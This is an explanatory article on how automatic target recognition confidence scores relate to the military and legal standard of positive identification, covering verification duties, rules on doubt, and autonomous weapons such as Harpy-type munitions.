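# Positive identification and confidence thresholds in machine target recognition

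## What positive identification and automatic target recognition are

Before an armed force attacks, it must make a positive identification (PID), which is a judgement that a particular person or object is, with reasonable certainty, a lawful military target. A commander or soldier answers for that judgement. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a class, such as tank, launcher or lorry, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A soldier may fire at a vehicle because the software has labelled it a missile launcher, or a weapon may attack the vehicle on the basis of that label with no soldier involved. The PID standard is not expressed as a number, so anyone who wants to use ATR in an attack has to decide how a confidence score relates to reasonable certainty.

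### Lawful targets and rules of engagement

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, allows forces to direct attacks at military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 use the term "military objective" without defining it. *Legitimate Military Objectives* recounts that states first agreed a binding definition in 1977, in a treaty called Protocol I. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. A tank qualifies by its nature. An ordinary lorry qualifies if it is carrying shells to a gun battery, but not if it is carrying flour to a bakery.

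For people, the distinction is between combatants, who are mainly members of armed forces, and civilians, who are everyone else. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain that protection if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. US doctrine, quoted in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), describes them as directives on the circumstances and limits within which American forces start or continue fighting the forces they meet. Some countries treat the rules as guidance and others as lawful commands, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a set of model rules by British, Canadian, Australian and American drafters. In every country the rules must stay within the law,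 but they are often stricter. A government may, for example, accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would permit. The model rules include a series on identifying targets, and soldiers usually encounter the PID requirement in orders of this kind. Most governments keep their actual orders secret, so outsiders seldom see them.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides positive identification (PID) into function and location, meaning what an object does and where it is. It also warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment has to come first. The warning matters because engineers use the word loosely. Schachter's *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), a textbook for designers and buyers of these systems, defines a target as any object of military interest and lists commercial vehicles among possible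 targets.

### From the sensor to the target report

An ATR system starts with a sensor, such as a video camera, an infrared camera or a synthetic aperture radar. The radar builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Side information comes with the image, such as the aircraft's position and height, the time, a terrain map and the range to the ground. The software needs the range to work out how large an object is. Without it, in Schachter's example, a hummingbird and a helicopter may look alike.

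The next step is detection, in which a fast, crude filter runs over the whole image and marks the places that stand out from their surroundings. Many of these are clutter, the engineers' word for things that resemble targets but are not, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees. Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed the classical design for radar images in 1993. In that design, a second stage analyses each marked region more closely and removes the clutter, and a third stage classifies what remains. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), "detection" once meant only the first, crude filter but now usually includes the removal of clutter, and everything after that is classification.

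The recogniser, the trained model inside the system, classifies each region by assigning it to one class from a fixed list. The organisation paying for the system normally specifies the classes, which form a tree in which a T-72 is a kind of tank and a tank is a kind of tracked vehicle. The list does not cover every vehicle, though it may include a class called "other". At a given level of the tree, the recogniser computes a score for each class, and the scores add up to 1. One region might receive 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for lorry and 0.05 for armoured personnel carrier. Often the system passes on only the highest score and its class name. That 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance only if the recogniser is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the regions it scores at 0.80 for tank turn out to be tanks.

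Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as identified. Until then, the software has only given each object a degree of "targetness", a term used in *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an earlier edition of Schachter's book. Lowering the threshold lets through more real targets but also more clutter. As the chapter points out, a system that declared a target at every pixel would find 100% of the targets and be useless.

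The software outputs a target report that gives, at a minimum, the object's position in the image and on the map, the class or classes assigned to it, and the scores. On a screen, the report may appear as a labelled box over the picture. The viewer may see less than the software received. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes one configuration in which the software works on 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the viewer watches 8-bit video at 30.

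Set against NATO's two components, the report supplies a location. Where NATO requires a function, it supplies the name of a class.

### What engineers mean by identification

Sensor engineers use a set of levels to grade how much an observer can make out through a sight or on a screen. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005), a report from the US Army's night vision laboratory, revised the definitions of the four traditional levels and added a fifth.

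| Level | What the observer can tell about a vehicle | What the observer can tell about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something there deserves a closer look | Something there deserves a closer look |
| Classification | Tracked or wheeled | Human or other animal |
| Recognition | Tank or personnel carrier; pick-up or saloon car | Carrying a long object in both hands |
| Identification | M1A2 or T80 tank; box lorry or articulated lorry | Carrying a rifle, a rake or a shovel |
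| Feature identification | Make and model of a civilian car | M16 or AK-47 rifle; a particular face |

In this scheme, detection means only that the observer has found a reason to zoom in or switch to another sensor. The observer has not yet concluded that the object is military. "Classification" is one coarse level of the scale, but a recogniser's classification stage may work at any level from rejecting clutter to determining the exact model. Usage also differs between programmes. In an American programme on telling friend from foe among people on foot, the developers counted a person as identified once the system could distinguish a large weapon from a plank or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, identification can mean matching a face to a name.

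None of the levels establishes whose side the object is on. Self and colleagues state this explicitly, changing earlier definitions from about 1992, under which identifying a vehicle's model also determined its allegiance. They do not explain the change, but a likely reason is that opposing armies now use the same equipment. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the enemy T-72 and the NATO T-72 among the cases that a simple tree of vehicle types handles badly. The problem is harder with people. Self and colleagues hold that telling a combatant from a non-combatant does not fit the scale at all. The observer has to combine several observations with knowledge of the situation, and weigh them all against the rules of engagement, before deciding whether to shoot.

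Software that correctly names a vehicle as a T-72 has identified it in the engineer's sense, but that may not meet the military standard. PID requires reasonable certainty that this T-72 is a lawful target, which means at the very least that it is not a friendly vehicle. Identifying a civilian model leaves even more doubt, since a two-door pick-up could be carrying fighters or a family.

### Who acts on the output

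How much harm a wrong label can do depends on who or what receives the report. Some ATR software helps image analysts by searching more imagery than people could, or by searching for longer than they could without tiring. The analyst then checks what it finds against other intelligence. Engineers call this aided target recognition. Schachter wrote in 2020 that most systems worked with a human in the loop and that people still made the final decision.

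A sight that cues a gunner uses the same methods under more pressure. The software draws a box round a candidate target, and the gunner decides whether to fire, usually within seconds and largely from the same sensor that produced the cue. In some cueing systems, the operator picks a vehicle type from a library beforehand and the software searches only for that type. Testers can be lenient with cueing systems. They may accept a box that falls between two adjacent vehicles, because the operator will see both and distinguish them.

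A third kind of system is a weapon that selects and engages targets itself. It carries a target profile, which is a stored description or learned pattern, and attacks what matches. Simple versions, such as homing torpedoes and some naval mines, have existed for decades. Schachter reserves the name "lethal autonomous robots" for mobile weapons that adapt their behaviour to changing surroundings and decide when and what to strike within guidelines people have given them. In 2020 he knew only of rudimentary ones, under development for narrow missions. When a weapon selects its own targets, no analyst or gunner looks at the report, and the threshold may be the last check before the attack.

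### False identifications and missed targets

A false identification occurs when the system declares a non-target to be a target. A missed target is a real target that the system fails to declare. Engineers more often call these errors false alarms and missed detections. They count both in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each actual class of object and a column for each result the system can report.

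Suppose an area holds 1,000 vehicles. Twenty are missile launchers, which the attacking force may lawfully strike, and 980 are civilian. At its chosen threshold, the recogniser flags 95% of the launchers and 1% of the civilian vehicles. It therefore flags 19 launchers, misses one, and also flags about 10 civilian vehicles.

| | Flagged as launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 19 | 1 (missed target) | 20 |
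| Civilian vehicle | 10 (false identifications) | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

The same matrix yields several measures of performance, and they give very different impressions. Along the rows, the probability of detection is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the probability of a false alarm is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. In the first column, 19 of the 29 flagged vehicles are launchers, or about 66%. This figure depends on the base rate, which is the share of launchers among all the vehicles in the area. Across the whole table, the system labelled 989 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, or 98.9%, but a recogniser that never flagged anything would score 98% because only 20 of the vehicles are launchers.

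Matrices from real trials are less tidy. The "truth" in the rows is often expert opinion, because analysts label the test images by eye, helped by instruments on the vehicles where there are any. Testers must also decide what counts as an error. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of a military lorry on the target list, where testers have to decide whether detecting the equivalent civilian lorry is a success or a false alarm. They can put the civilian lorry in a "don't care" class, which doesn't affect the score. That may be sensible for comparing sensors, but a recogniser tested this way could flag any number of civilian lorries as targets without lowering its score. For the force in the earlier example, each of the ten civilian vehicles is a false identification, however closely it resembles a launcher.

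An operator who picks one of the 29 flagged vehicles sees its position on the map, the word "launcher" and a score above the threshold. The vehicle may be one of the 19 launchers or one of the 10 civilian vehicles. Does a flag from this system count as positive identification?

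## How certain an attacker must be before firing

Armed forces define PID in only a sentence or two. *Annex E (Consolidated ROE) to 3-187 FRAGO 02, OPORD 02-005*, a leaked American order, set out the rules of engagement for forces under the US-led division in Baghdad. It cites no orders later than 2005. It required PID of every target before an engagement and defined PID as "reasonable certainty that the individual or object of attack is a legitimate military target". The definition also tied legitimacy to the rules of engagement, so a lawful target could still fall outside it.

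The annex listed the Mahdi Army, a militia that followed the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, among the "declared hostile forces". *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook*, explains that soldiers may attack members of such a force because of who they are, without waiting for a hostile act. But the annex also suspended the declaration for the Mahdi Army, so even a soldier who was certain he had identified a Mahdi fighter could fire only in self-defence, if the fighter was attacking or about to attack.

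NATO defines positive identification (PID) as recognition based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics. According to a note to the definition, this recognition gives reasonable certainty that a "functionally and geospatially defined" entity is a valid military objective. In Baghdad, PID meant the certainty itself. Under both definitions, somebody has to conclude that the target is lawful, and a sensor reading is evidence for that conclusion. NATO's definition applies only within a single publication, whose procedures do not cover close combat.

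### How forces identify a target

NATO lists several means of identification, each of which provides different information about a target. Visual recognition, directly or through a camera, can show what kind of object is there and sometimes what its crew is doing. Electronic support systems pick up radio and radar emissions. An air-defence radar has a characteristic signal, so these systems can often identify the type of radar from far away, but they can't detect it once the crew switches it off.

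Identification friend or foe systems send a coded query, and a friendly aircraft or vehicle with the right equipment returns a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A civilian aircraft, or a friendly one with a broken transponder, would also fail to reply correctly.

Non-cooperative target recognition compares an object's signature, such as the pattern of its radar echoes, with stored examples, so it needs no reply from the object. ATR software is one way of doing this. For people, NATO also lists biometric devices, which match a face or fingerprint to a record. A match establishes who someone is, but it does not show what that person is doing or whether they have surrendered.

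Each method leaves gaps, so commanders may ask for more than one. Under NATO's procedure for time-sensitive targets, which need an immediate response, the joint force commander sets minimum requirements for positive identification (PID) in advance. The type of target and its location, such as a city, affect the decision. Under the doctrine, a commander may need data from several sensors or sources to reach "the confidence level required", but that level is not defined.

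A sample planning table in the same doctrine shows how the requirement can look in practice. Under one row, forces should engage a loaded Scud launcher immediately if it is within range of NATO troops or key infrastructure. That row gives the authorised collateral damage as a number, which refers to a level in a standard estimation method. For PID, it requires input from the intelligence and operations staffs, while the row for an enemy political leader requires input from intelligence alone.

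Evidence can also come from how people behave. Soldiers who may fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent have to judge whether an attack is under way or imminent. *Rules of Engagement* describes how the layout of a checkpoint can help. Signs, loudspeakers, barricades and warning shots give an approaching driver several chances to slow down, and the soldiers can infer something about his intentions from each response. The method is much harder to use on a patrol or in a convoy, according to the chapter, because soldiers can't arrange the ground beforehand. The chapter doesn't mention that a driver may also fail to stop because he is frightened or hasn't understood the signal, a problem for any attempt to infer intent from a response.

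### Who makes the identification and how they keep it

Under the Baghdad annex, the commander on the scene was responsible for establishing PID when troops were in contact with the enemy. For a "fleeting" target, the commander who approved the strike was responsible. The annex reserved that category for valuable targets that would soon disappear, belonged to a declared hostile force or a designated terrorist group, and left no time for a formal estimate of collateral damage. The approving officer could be a divisional commander some distance away, who would have to rely on other people's reports and sensors.

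The regional headquarters above these officers, which run American operations, write the procedures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, directed them to establish PID processes and requirements for developing and engaging targets. It also reworded one of the method's basic questions to clarify that PID is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. That analyst works out what a bomb would do to the surroundings of a target that someone else has identified.

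An identification can go out of date within seconds. In one of NATO's targeting sequences, forces find a target, fix its position and then track it continuously until the engagement is over. Tracking maintains PID, keeps the position current and gathers information on the movements of nearby civilians. A break in tracking matters because location is one of NATO's two components of PID. Suppose a drone crew identifies a missile launcher, which then drives into a tunnel. Three large vehicles come out at the other end. The crew still knows a launcher is in the area, but no longer knows which vehicle it is.

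NATO doesn't specify what the crew should do next, but it requires forces to distinguish every target as a lawful military objective before they engage it, so the crew has to identify the launcher again or hold fire. The pocket card that American land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 instructed soldiers without positive identification to contact the next higher commander for a decision. The card did not specify what evidence the commander would have that the soldier lacked.

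### Planned and unplanned attacks

How much an attacker must still confirm through positive identification depends on what the force established before the target came into view. In deliberate targeting, a force plans attacks on targets it already knows about. Staff first record what the object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence officers check the accuracy of the supporting material, and a validation board considers whether an attack would comply with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. An aircraft or gun battery receives the task only after these steps.

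By the time a target is about to be attacked, the force has already made most of the legal judgement. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the role of PID at this point as confirming that the person or object is the validated target. If the board has approved a particular ammunition depot, the pilot must make sure that the building below is that depot. The pilot must also watch for changes, because NATO requires forces to cancel or suspend an engagement if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

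Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for this process, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on a list and have only now come into view. Others are unexpected, and the force has to develop, validate and prioritise them on the spot. Sari notes that the same criteria apply less formally and more quickly, and cites American doctrine that staff might not describe such targets in the same detail before an attack. For an unexpected target, the whole judgement depends on PID. The crew must decide what the object is and whether it is a lawful target, often from a few minutes of video.

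Some attacks combine the two. NATO's "on-call" targets go through the deliberate process, but forces attack them only after locating them. Mobile missile launchers suit this approach well because planners can decide in advance that a certain type is a lawful target and then search for one. ATR is most attractive for this kind of task, since the software has to find an instance of a class that people have already approved.

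A third category, combat engagement, happens too quickly for either process. A platoon under fire from a tree line has no target list or validation board, so the people on the scene make the judgement.

NATO states that validating a target does not relieve lower-level commanders of their duties under the law and the rules of engagement. A pilot who receives a validated target and sees children playing on its roof also cannot rely on that validation to justify an attack.

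### The treaty rules on verification and doubt

The legal rules behind PID are in Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must first do everything feasible to check that the targets are military objectives. According to Sari, the duty is also part of customary international law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty, including the United States.

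Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the person or object under attack is the one that decision was about. For a suspected launcher, an attacker might obtain drone video, check it against a second source because decoys are common, conclude that an enemy launcher is a military objective, and confirm that the vehicle in the sight is the one in the video. An error in any of these steps can lead to an attack on the wrong target.

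The duty requires an attacker to make an effort, but not to succeed. An attacker who took every feasible step and still hit a civilian lorry has not necessarily broken the rule. An attacker who fired without checking may have broken it even if the lorry was carrying rockets. Investigators therefore have to ask what the attacker knew, and could have found out, before firing. NATO says that those carrying out an engagement rely on the facts available to them "and those that they should reasonably have obtained".

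An attacker must do only what is "feasible" to verify a target. NATO explains the term as what is practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time and the information reasonably available. A drone crew watching a parked vehicle, with several hours of fuel left and no one in danger, can feasibly wait, change the viewing angle or ask for another sensor. An infantry section taking fire from the same vehicle can feasibly do very little. The same duty therefore requires far more of the drone crew. Better equipment also increases what is required, because a force that could easily have taken a second look will struggle to explain why it did not.

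Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to consider that person one. Article 52(3) similarly requires an attacker who doubts whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is making an effective contribution to military action to presume that it is not. This rule would cover an ordinary lorry but not a tank. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that doubt can prevent an attack on other kinds of object too.

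The verification rule requires an attacker to first do what is feasible to find out what the target is. If doubt remains, the doubt rules in Articles 50 and 52 determine whether the attack can go ahead. Having done everything feasible doesn't by itself permit the attacker to fire, even when there is no means of checking further.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough to stop an attack. Schmitt and Schauss recount that some delegates to the conference that drafted the treaty wanted a sharper rule that soldiers would find easier to understand. Australia proposed that the presumption for persons last until the person's status had been established. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that it last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments. In the debate on objects, some delegates asked for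 an exception for zones where opposing troops were in contact, because they feared that soldiers would otherwise ignore the rule. The final text has no such exception.

Read literally, the articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading as contrary to the way states have long fought. Few attackers can rule out every innocent explanation for what they see, even when the target looks like a tank. There is wider agreement that an attacker may not act on mere speculation, which is the position in both an influential commentary by participants in the 1970s negotiations and the US Law of War Manual. These views leave a wide range of possible thresholds between speculation and complete certainty.

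### How much doubt states accept

Governments and experts have tried to narrow the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, published a commentary on the treaty in 1987. Britain and France attached statements when they ratified it, and Britain repeated its position in a 2004 military manual. The United States sets out its view in its Law of War Manual, revised in July 2023. Experts published a manual on air and missile warfare in 2009. The table compares these texts with PID and with a stricter American policy from 2013.

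| Text | What it asks of an attacker who is in doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Treat the person as a civilian; presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | Treaty law for the states that have joined |
| ICRC commentary on Article 57 (1987) | Seek more information, even if there is only "slight doubt" | Interpretation; not binding |
| French statement on ratification (2001) | Apply the presumption, but without overriding a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation | France's reservation to the treaty |
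| UK manual (2004) | Treat a person as a civilian if there is "substantial doubt" after assessing the available information | Britain's reading of the treaty |
| US manual, 2016 edition | Decide in good faith on the information available at the time | US view of the law, now revised |
| US manual, July 2023 revision | Presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives | Current US view of the law |
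| Air and missile warfare manual (2009) | Hold fire if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker do so | Expert restatement; not binding |
| PID in the Baghdad annex and NATO doctrine | Reach reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate | Military orders and doctrine |
| US counterterrorism policy (2013) | Reach near certainty about the target, and near certainty that the strike will not injure or kill non-combatants | Government policy |

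The ICRC's "slight doubt" and Britain's "substantial doubt" apply at different stages of a commander's decision. The ICRC phrase comes from a passage on verification, under which a commander who has even slight doubt must ask for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. The British phrase describes the doubt that prevents an attack once the commander has assessed the information. A commander could follow both by investigating every slight doubt and then attacking if only a slight doubt remained. In their discussion of Articles 50 and 52, Schmitt and Schauss found that the same ICRC commentary does not indicate what degree of doubt rules out an attack.

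Britain's standard of "substantial" doubt is also somewhat flexible. Its manual says the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that military considerations therefore help determine whether a doubt is substantial. For example, an unclear image of a man with a long object might stop a distant aircraft from attacking, but not a soldier from shooting if the object is pointed at him.

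In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the ICRC accepted that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The factors it listed were the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm an error would cause to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Scholars disagree on whether this means one minimum level of certainty or a level that varies with the stakes, which matters when choosing a threshold for a machine.

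The American position has shifted more than once. Schmitt and Schauss point out that NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine contained a presumption of civilian status for objects, and that the United States recorded no reservation to it. When NATO reissued the doctrine in 2021, the United States entered a reservation. It stated that customary law contains no such presumption for either persons or objects, and warned that one might demand a degree of certainty at odds with "the realities of combat". Less than two years later, the Department of Defense revised its manual to require commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates otherwise.

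Under the revision, an attacker must have information indicating that the target is a military objective. The revision doesn't specify how strong that information must be, and a single poor image might "indicate" something. The good-faith test in the earlier edition required an honest decision on the available information, so a commander could pass it by honestly trusting a recogniser that performs badly. A test of reasonableness, like the one in the air and missile warfare manual, would let an investigator ask whether a sensible commander would have trusted the recogniser.

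### Near certainty and other policies

The highest standard in the table was presented as policy rather than law. It comes from rules the White House published in May 2013 for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from areas of active hostilities. The rules required near certainty both that the target had been correctly identified and that non-combatants would not be harmed. An attacker who was completely sure of having found a wanted man could still have to hold fire because his family was with him. The law would not always have forbidden that strike, because it can allow attacks that are likely to harm some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

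A government can tighten or relax such a policy without changing its legal obligations. In February 2025 American officials told CBS News that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signed a directive easing limits on commanders' authority to order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. That September, after the Pentagon had begun cutting its civilian-protection staff, he told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". Neither the report nor the speech included a new definition of PID, and because the orders are usually secret, a change to the definition might not become public.

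PID began as a practical instruction. Under attack procedures in the Gulf War of 1990–91, pilots were not to release a weapon if they could not positively identify the target. Schmitt and Schauss, who draw on the history of the term in John Merriam's *Affirmative Target Identification* (2016), write that the US military adopted PID for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. It gave soldiers a way to apply the legal duty to distinguish military from civilian targets. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the widespread use of PID among the United States and its allies does not show that the law requires any specific level of certainty.

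They also dislike the name "positive identification" because "positive" suggests a fixed threshold, while they think what the law requires depends on the circumstances. They report that the name confused American and allied forces they taught about what the law demands.

### Where PID is stricter than the law and where it is weaker

Positive identification can be stricter than the law because the people who write rules of engagement can add conditions to it. The suspended status of the Mahdi Army was one such condition. A commander can add another by requiring two independent sensors before a strike in a city. Schmitt and Schauss object to this practice because it blurs the line between legal duties and policy choices. A soldier who fires without a required second sensor has disobeyed an order, but he may not have broken the law of armed conflict if the first sensor gave overwhelming evidence.

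PID is less demanding in another respect, because its definition covers how sure the attacker must be but not how hard the attacker must look. Suppose a crew has a clear infrared image of a vehicle that resembles a launcher and is reasonably certain of what it sees. The vehicle is not moving, and a second drone with a daylight camera is two minutes away. If the crew fires without waiting, it has met the definition of PID but has not done everything feasible to verify the target. If the daylight camera would have shown a crane lorry, the legal problem is that the crew did not wait.

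NATO's doctrine puts the duty to verify in the same paragraph as the requirement for positive identification (PID). A soldier's card has room only for a short definition of PID and leaves that duty out. The omission matters more when a machine supplies the identification, because a high confidence score can make a further check seem pointless. If a system reported a target as soon as its score reached an approved level, every attack would satisfy a numerical version of PID, but whether the force should have checked again would still be an open legal question.

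Completing a procedure is different from complying with the law. A target may receive every required review and approval on the basis of intelligence that someone should have questioned. Conversely, a patrol that skips a reporting step while under fire may still have done everything feasible to identify the person shooting at it.

### The absence of a percentage

None of the official texts compared here gives the required certainty as a percentage. The treaty refers to "doubt" without a qualifier, the British manual to "substantial doubt", the definitions of PID to "reasonable certainty", and the 2013 policy to "near certainty". In these documents, no government defines reasonable certainty as 90% or near certainty as 99%.

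The military does use percentages elsewhere in the same process. The first three levels of analysis in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method for estimating collateral damage use a limit of less than a 10% probability of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. The fourth level uses a limit of less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from the blast. Engineers can set such limits because they can detonate the same type of bomb many times and measure the results. An identification in combat concerns one object in one place, and the attacker often never learns whether it was right.

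Official texts give no number for the certainty required. This leaves commanders room to judge, but engineers cannot use the texts to decide where to set a threshold. In the earlier example, a recogniser flagged 29 vehicles as launchers, and 10 of them were civilian. A commander who knew this and had no other evidence could hardly claim to be reasonably certain about any one of them, and a chance of about one in three of hitting a civilian vehicle would count as substantial doubt on most readings. If one flagged vehicle in 50 were civilian, it would be unclear from the texts whether the commander was certain enough to fire.

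## From a recognised object to a lawful target

A recogniser that classified every vehicle correctly could still lead an attacker to an unlawful target. It identifies the type of object, but the object's legal status often depends on other facts, such as who is using it and for what. A correct classification is stronger evidence of legal status for some classes than for others.

### What a class name proves

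Recognising an object comes closest to establishing that it is a lawful target when the object is military by nature, such as a tank, warship or air-defence radar. An enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target, so once software has correctly identified a tank, the main remaining question is whose it is. But software may also correctly label a burnt-out hull or a museum exhibit as a tank, and destroying either would bring no military advantage, which the treaty's definition also requires.

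Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, and a label such as "bridge", "hotel" or "house" is correct whether or not the object qualifies. A bridge may qualify by location if it is the only crossing a retreating army can reach. Purpose means intended future use, so a hotel that an army has requisitioned as a headquarters for next week may qualify before any soldier arrives. A camera would show nothing unusual there. A house with a machine gun in the attic qualifies by use, and may become civilian again when the gun crew leaves.

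The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how armed forces have mostly avoided this problem. They typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. A target profile might consist of the shape, infrared signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC considers such profiles ill-suited to objects that are military by purpose or use, because the status of these objects depends on subtle cues in the surroundings.

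A person can stop being a lawful target in the seconds before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders or is badly wounded, or a civilian stops taking part in the fighting. A recogniser can learn features that often accompany these changes, such as raised arms, a white cloth or a body lying still. But a man lying still may be wounded, asleep or taking aim. In a working paper for treaty talks in August, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants. It also said they might violate the rule against "no quarter", meaning warfare that leaves no survivors.

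Identifying a place differs from identifying a person. A building stays put, so a force can use its coordinates to find it again years later, but the coordinates don't show that the occupants have changed. A person moves, and an observer who loses sight of him also loses the identification. Sari finds both problems in national manuals. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. The Norwegian manual requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

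An attacker also cannot rely on the character of a whole district. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the defence tried to justify attacks by describing the zones where they took place. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the argument and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants, and between civilian and military objects.

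### The four parts of verification in two weapons

Sari's account of verification also starts from the particular case. The duty to verify applies to the specific object a sensor has detected. Even if an attacker is right that mobile rocket launchers, as a class, are military objectives, the attacker must still establish whether this object is a launcher or a lorry. All four parts of the duty (gathering information, judging its reliability, characterising the target in law and linking that judgement to the particular object) must therefore be complete for each object before the weapon hits it.

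When a weapon picks its own targets, the operator and the machine share this work. Sari shows how with two models, each a simplified version of a real weapon.

The Harpy is a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries that attacks air-defence radars. The operator programs an area before launch and does not need to know where any radar is. The weapon circles there, searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of known hostile systems. If an emission matches, the weapon dives on the emitter, but it breaks off automatically if the radar goes silent before impact.

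The other is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets by camera. In standard use, according to the manufacturer, the pilot selects a target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon, so a person has already chosen what to hit. Sari instead supposes that an operator sends the weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. The weapon classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates, chooses one and tracks it until impact.

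| Part of verification | Harpy-type weapon | SPICE-250-type weapon in Sari's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator sets the search area; weapon detects radar emissions in it | Operator sets the search area; weapon searches it by camera |
| Judging reliability | Operator fixes the certainty required; weapon compares each emission with its library | Operator fixes the certainty required; weapon compares each image with learned features |
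| Legal characterisation | Operator decides before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | Operator decides before launch that the chosen types are lawful targets |
| Linking it to the particular object | Weapon, when an emission matches | Weapon, when it classifies, selects and tracks a vehicle |

In both models, the operator completes the legal characterisation for a whole category of objects, and the weapon applies it to an individual object. The operator also sets the confidence threshold, so this is one of the few points at which a person's view of how much doubt is acceptable affects the attack.

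The machine has more to do in the SPICE-250 model. A Harpy recognises a radar by the same emission that puts it in the category. The camera-guided weapon relies on learned features, such as the outline of a hull and barrel, as proxies for the legally relevant facts. Sari points out that the weapon's reliability depends on how well those features match the legal category. It must also keep track of the right vehicle between detection and strike, which the Harpy barely has to do because it attacks as soon as it confirms a match. Sari also cautions that if the weapon could adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would no longer be simply applying a legal decision that a person had made.

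The Harpy's advantage is narrower than Sari's description suggests, because an emission reveals the type of radar but not its owner. If both sides, or a neutral neighbour, operate the same model, the library would match all of their radars. The operator has to rule out that possibility when choosing the area, using intelligence the weapon does not carry.

Neither model gives the weapon information about what is beside the target, but an attacker must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of a strike. Sari argues that nobody can make that comparison before the weapon has found a particular target, since the harm depends on where the target is. He sees three possible solutions. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though he thinks current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or it can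 abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would rule out many lawful and useful attacks.

### Whether a machine may make the legal determination

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that this judgement "cannot be delegated to machine processes". As Sari reports, it accepts that machines may perform technical tasks that contribute to the judgement. An autonomous weapon acts without people once it is active, so on this view the user must judge beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is running. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

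Nobody could make that judgement about a weapon that roams a city for a week. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and number of strikes, and keeps them away from civilians. The treaty would also ban weapons that users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and weapons that target people. The ICRC has separately asked the states negotiating on the subject to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

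Sari disputes the ICRC's position that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. He argues that a weapon that senses an emission and matches it to a library with a required level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which are part of the legal duty under Article 57. He does not think these tasks can be clearly separated from the "determination of lawfulness". His main objection is that the duty applies to a particular object, and there is no such object yet when the operator switches the weapon on, so the operator cannot complete the duty then. If only people may complete it, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

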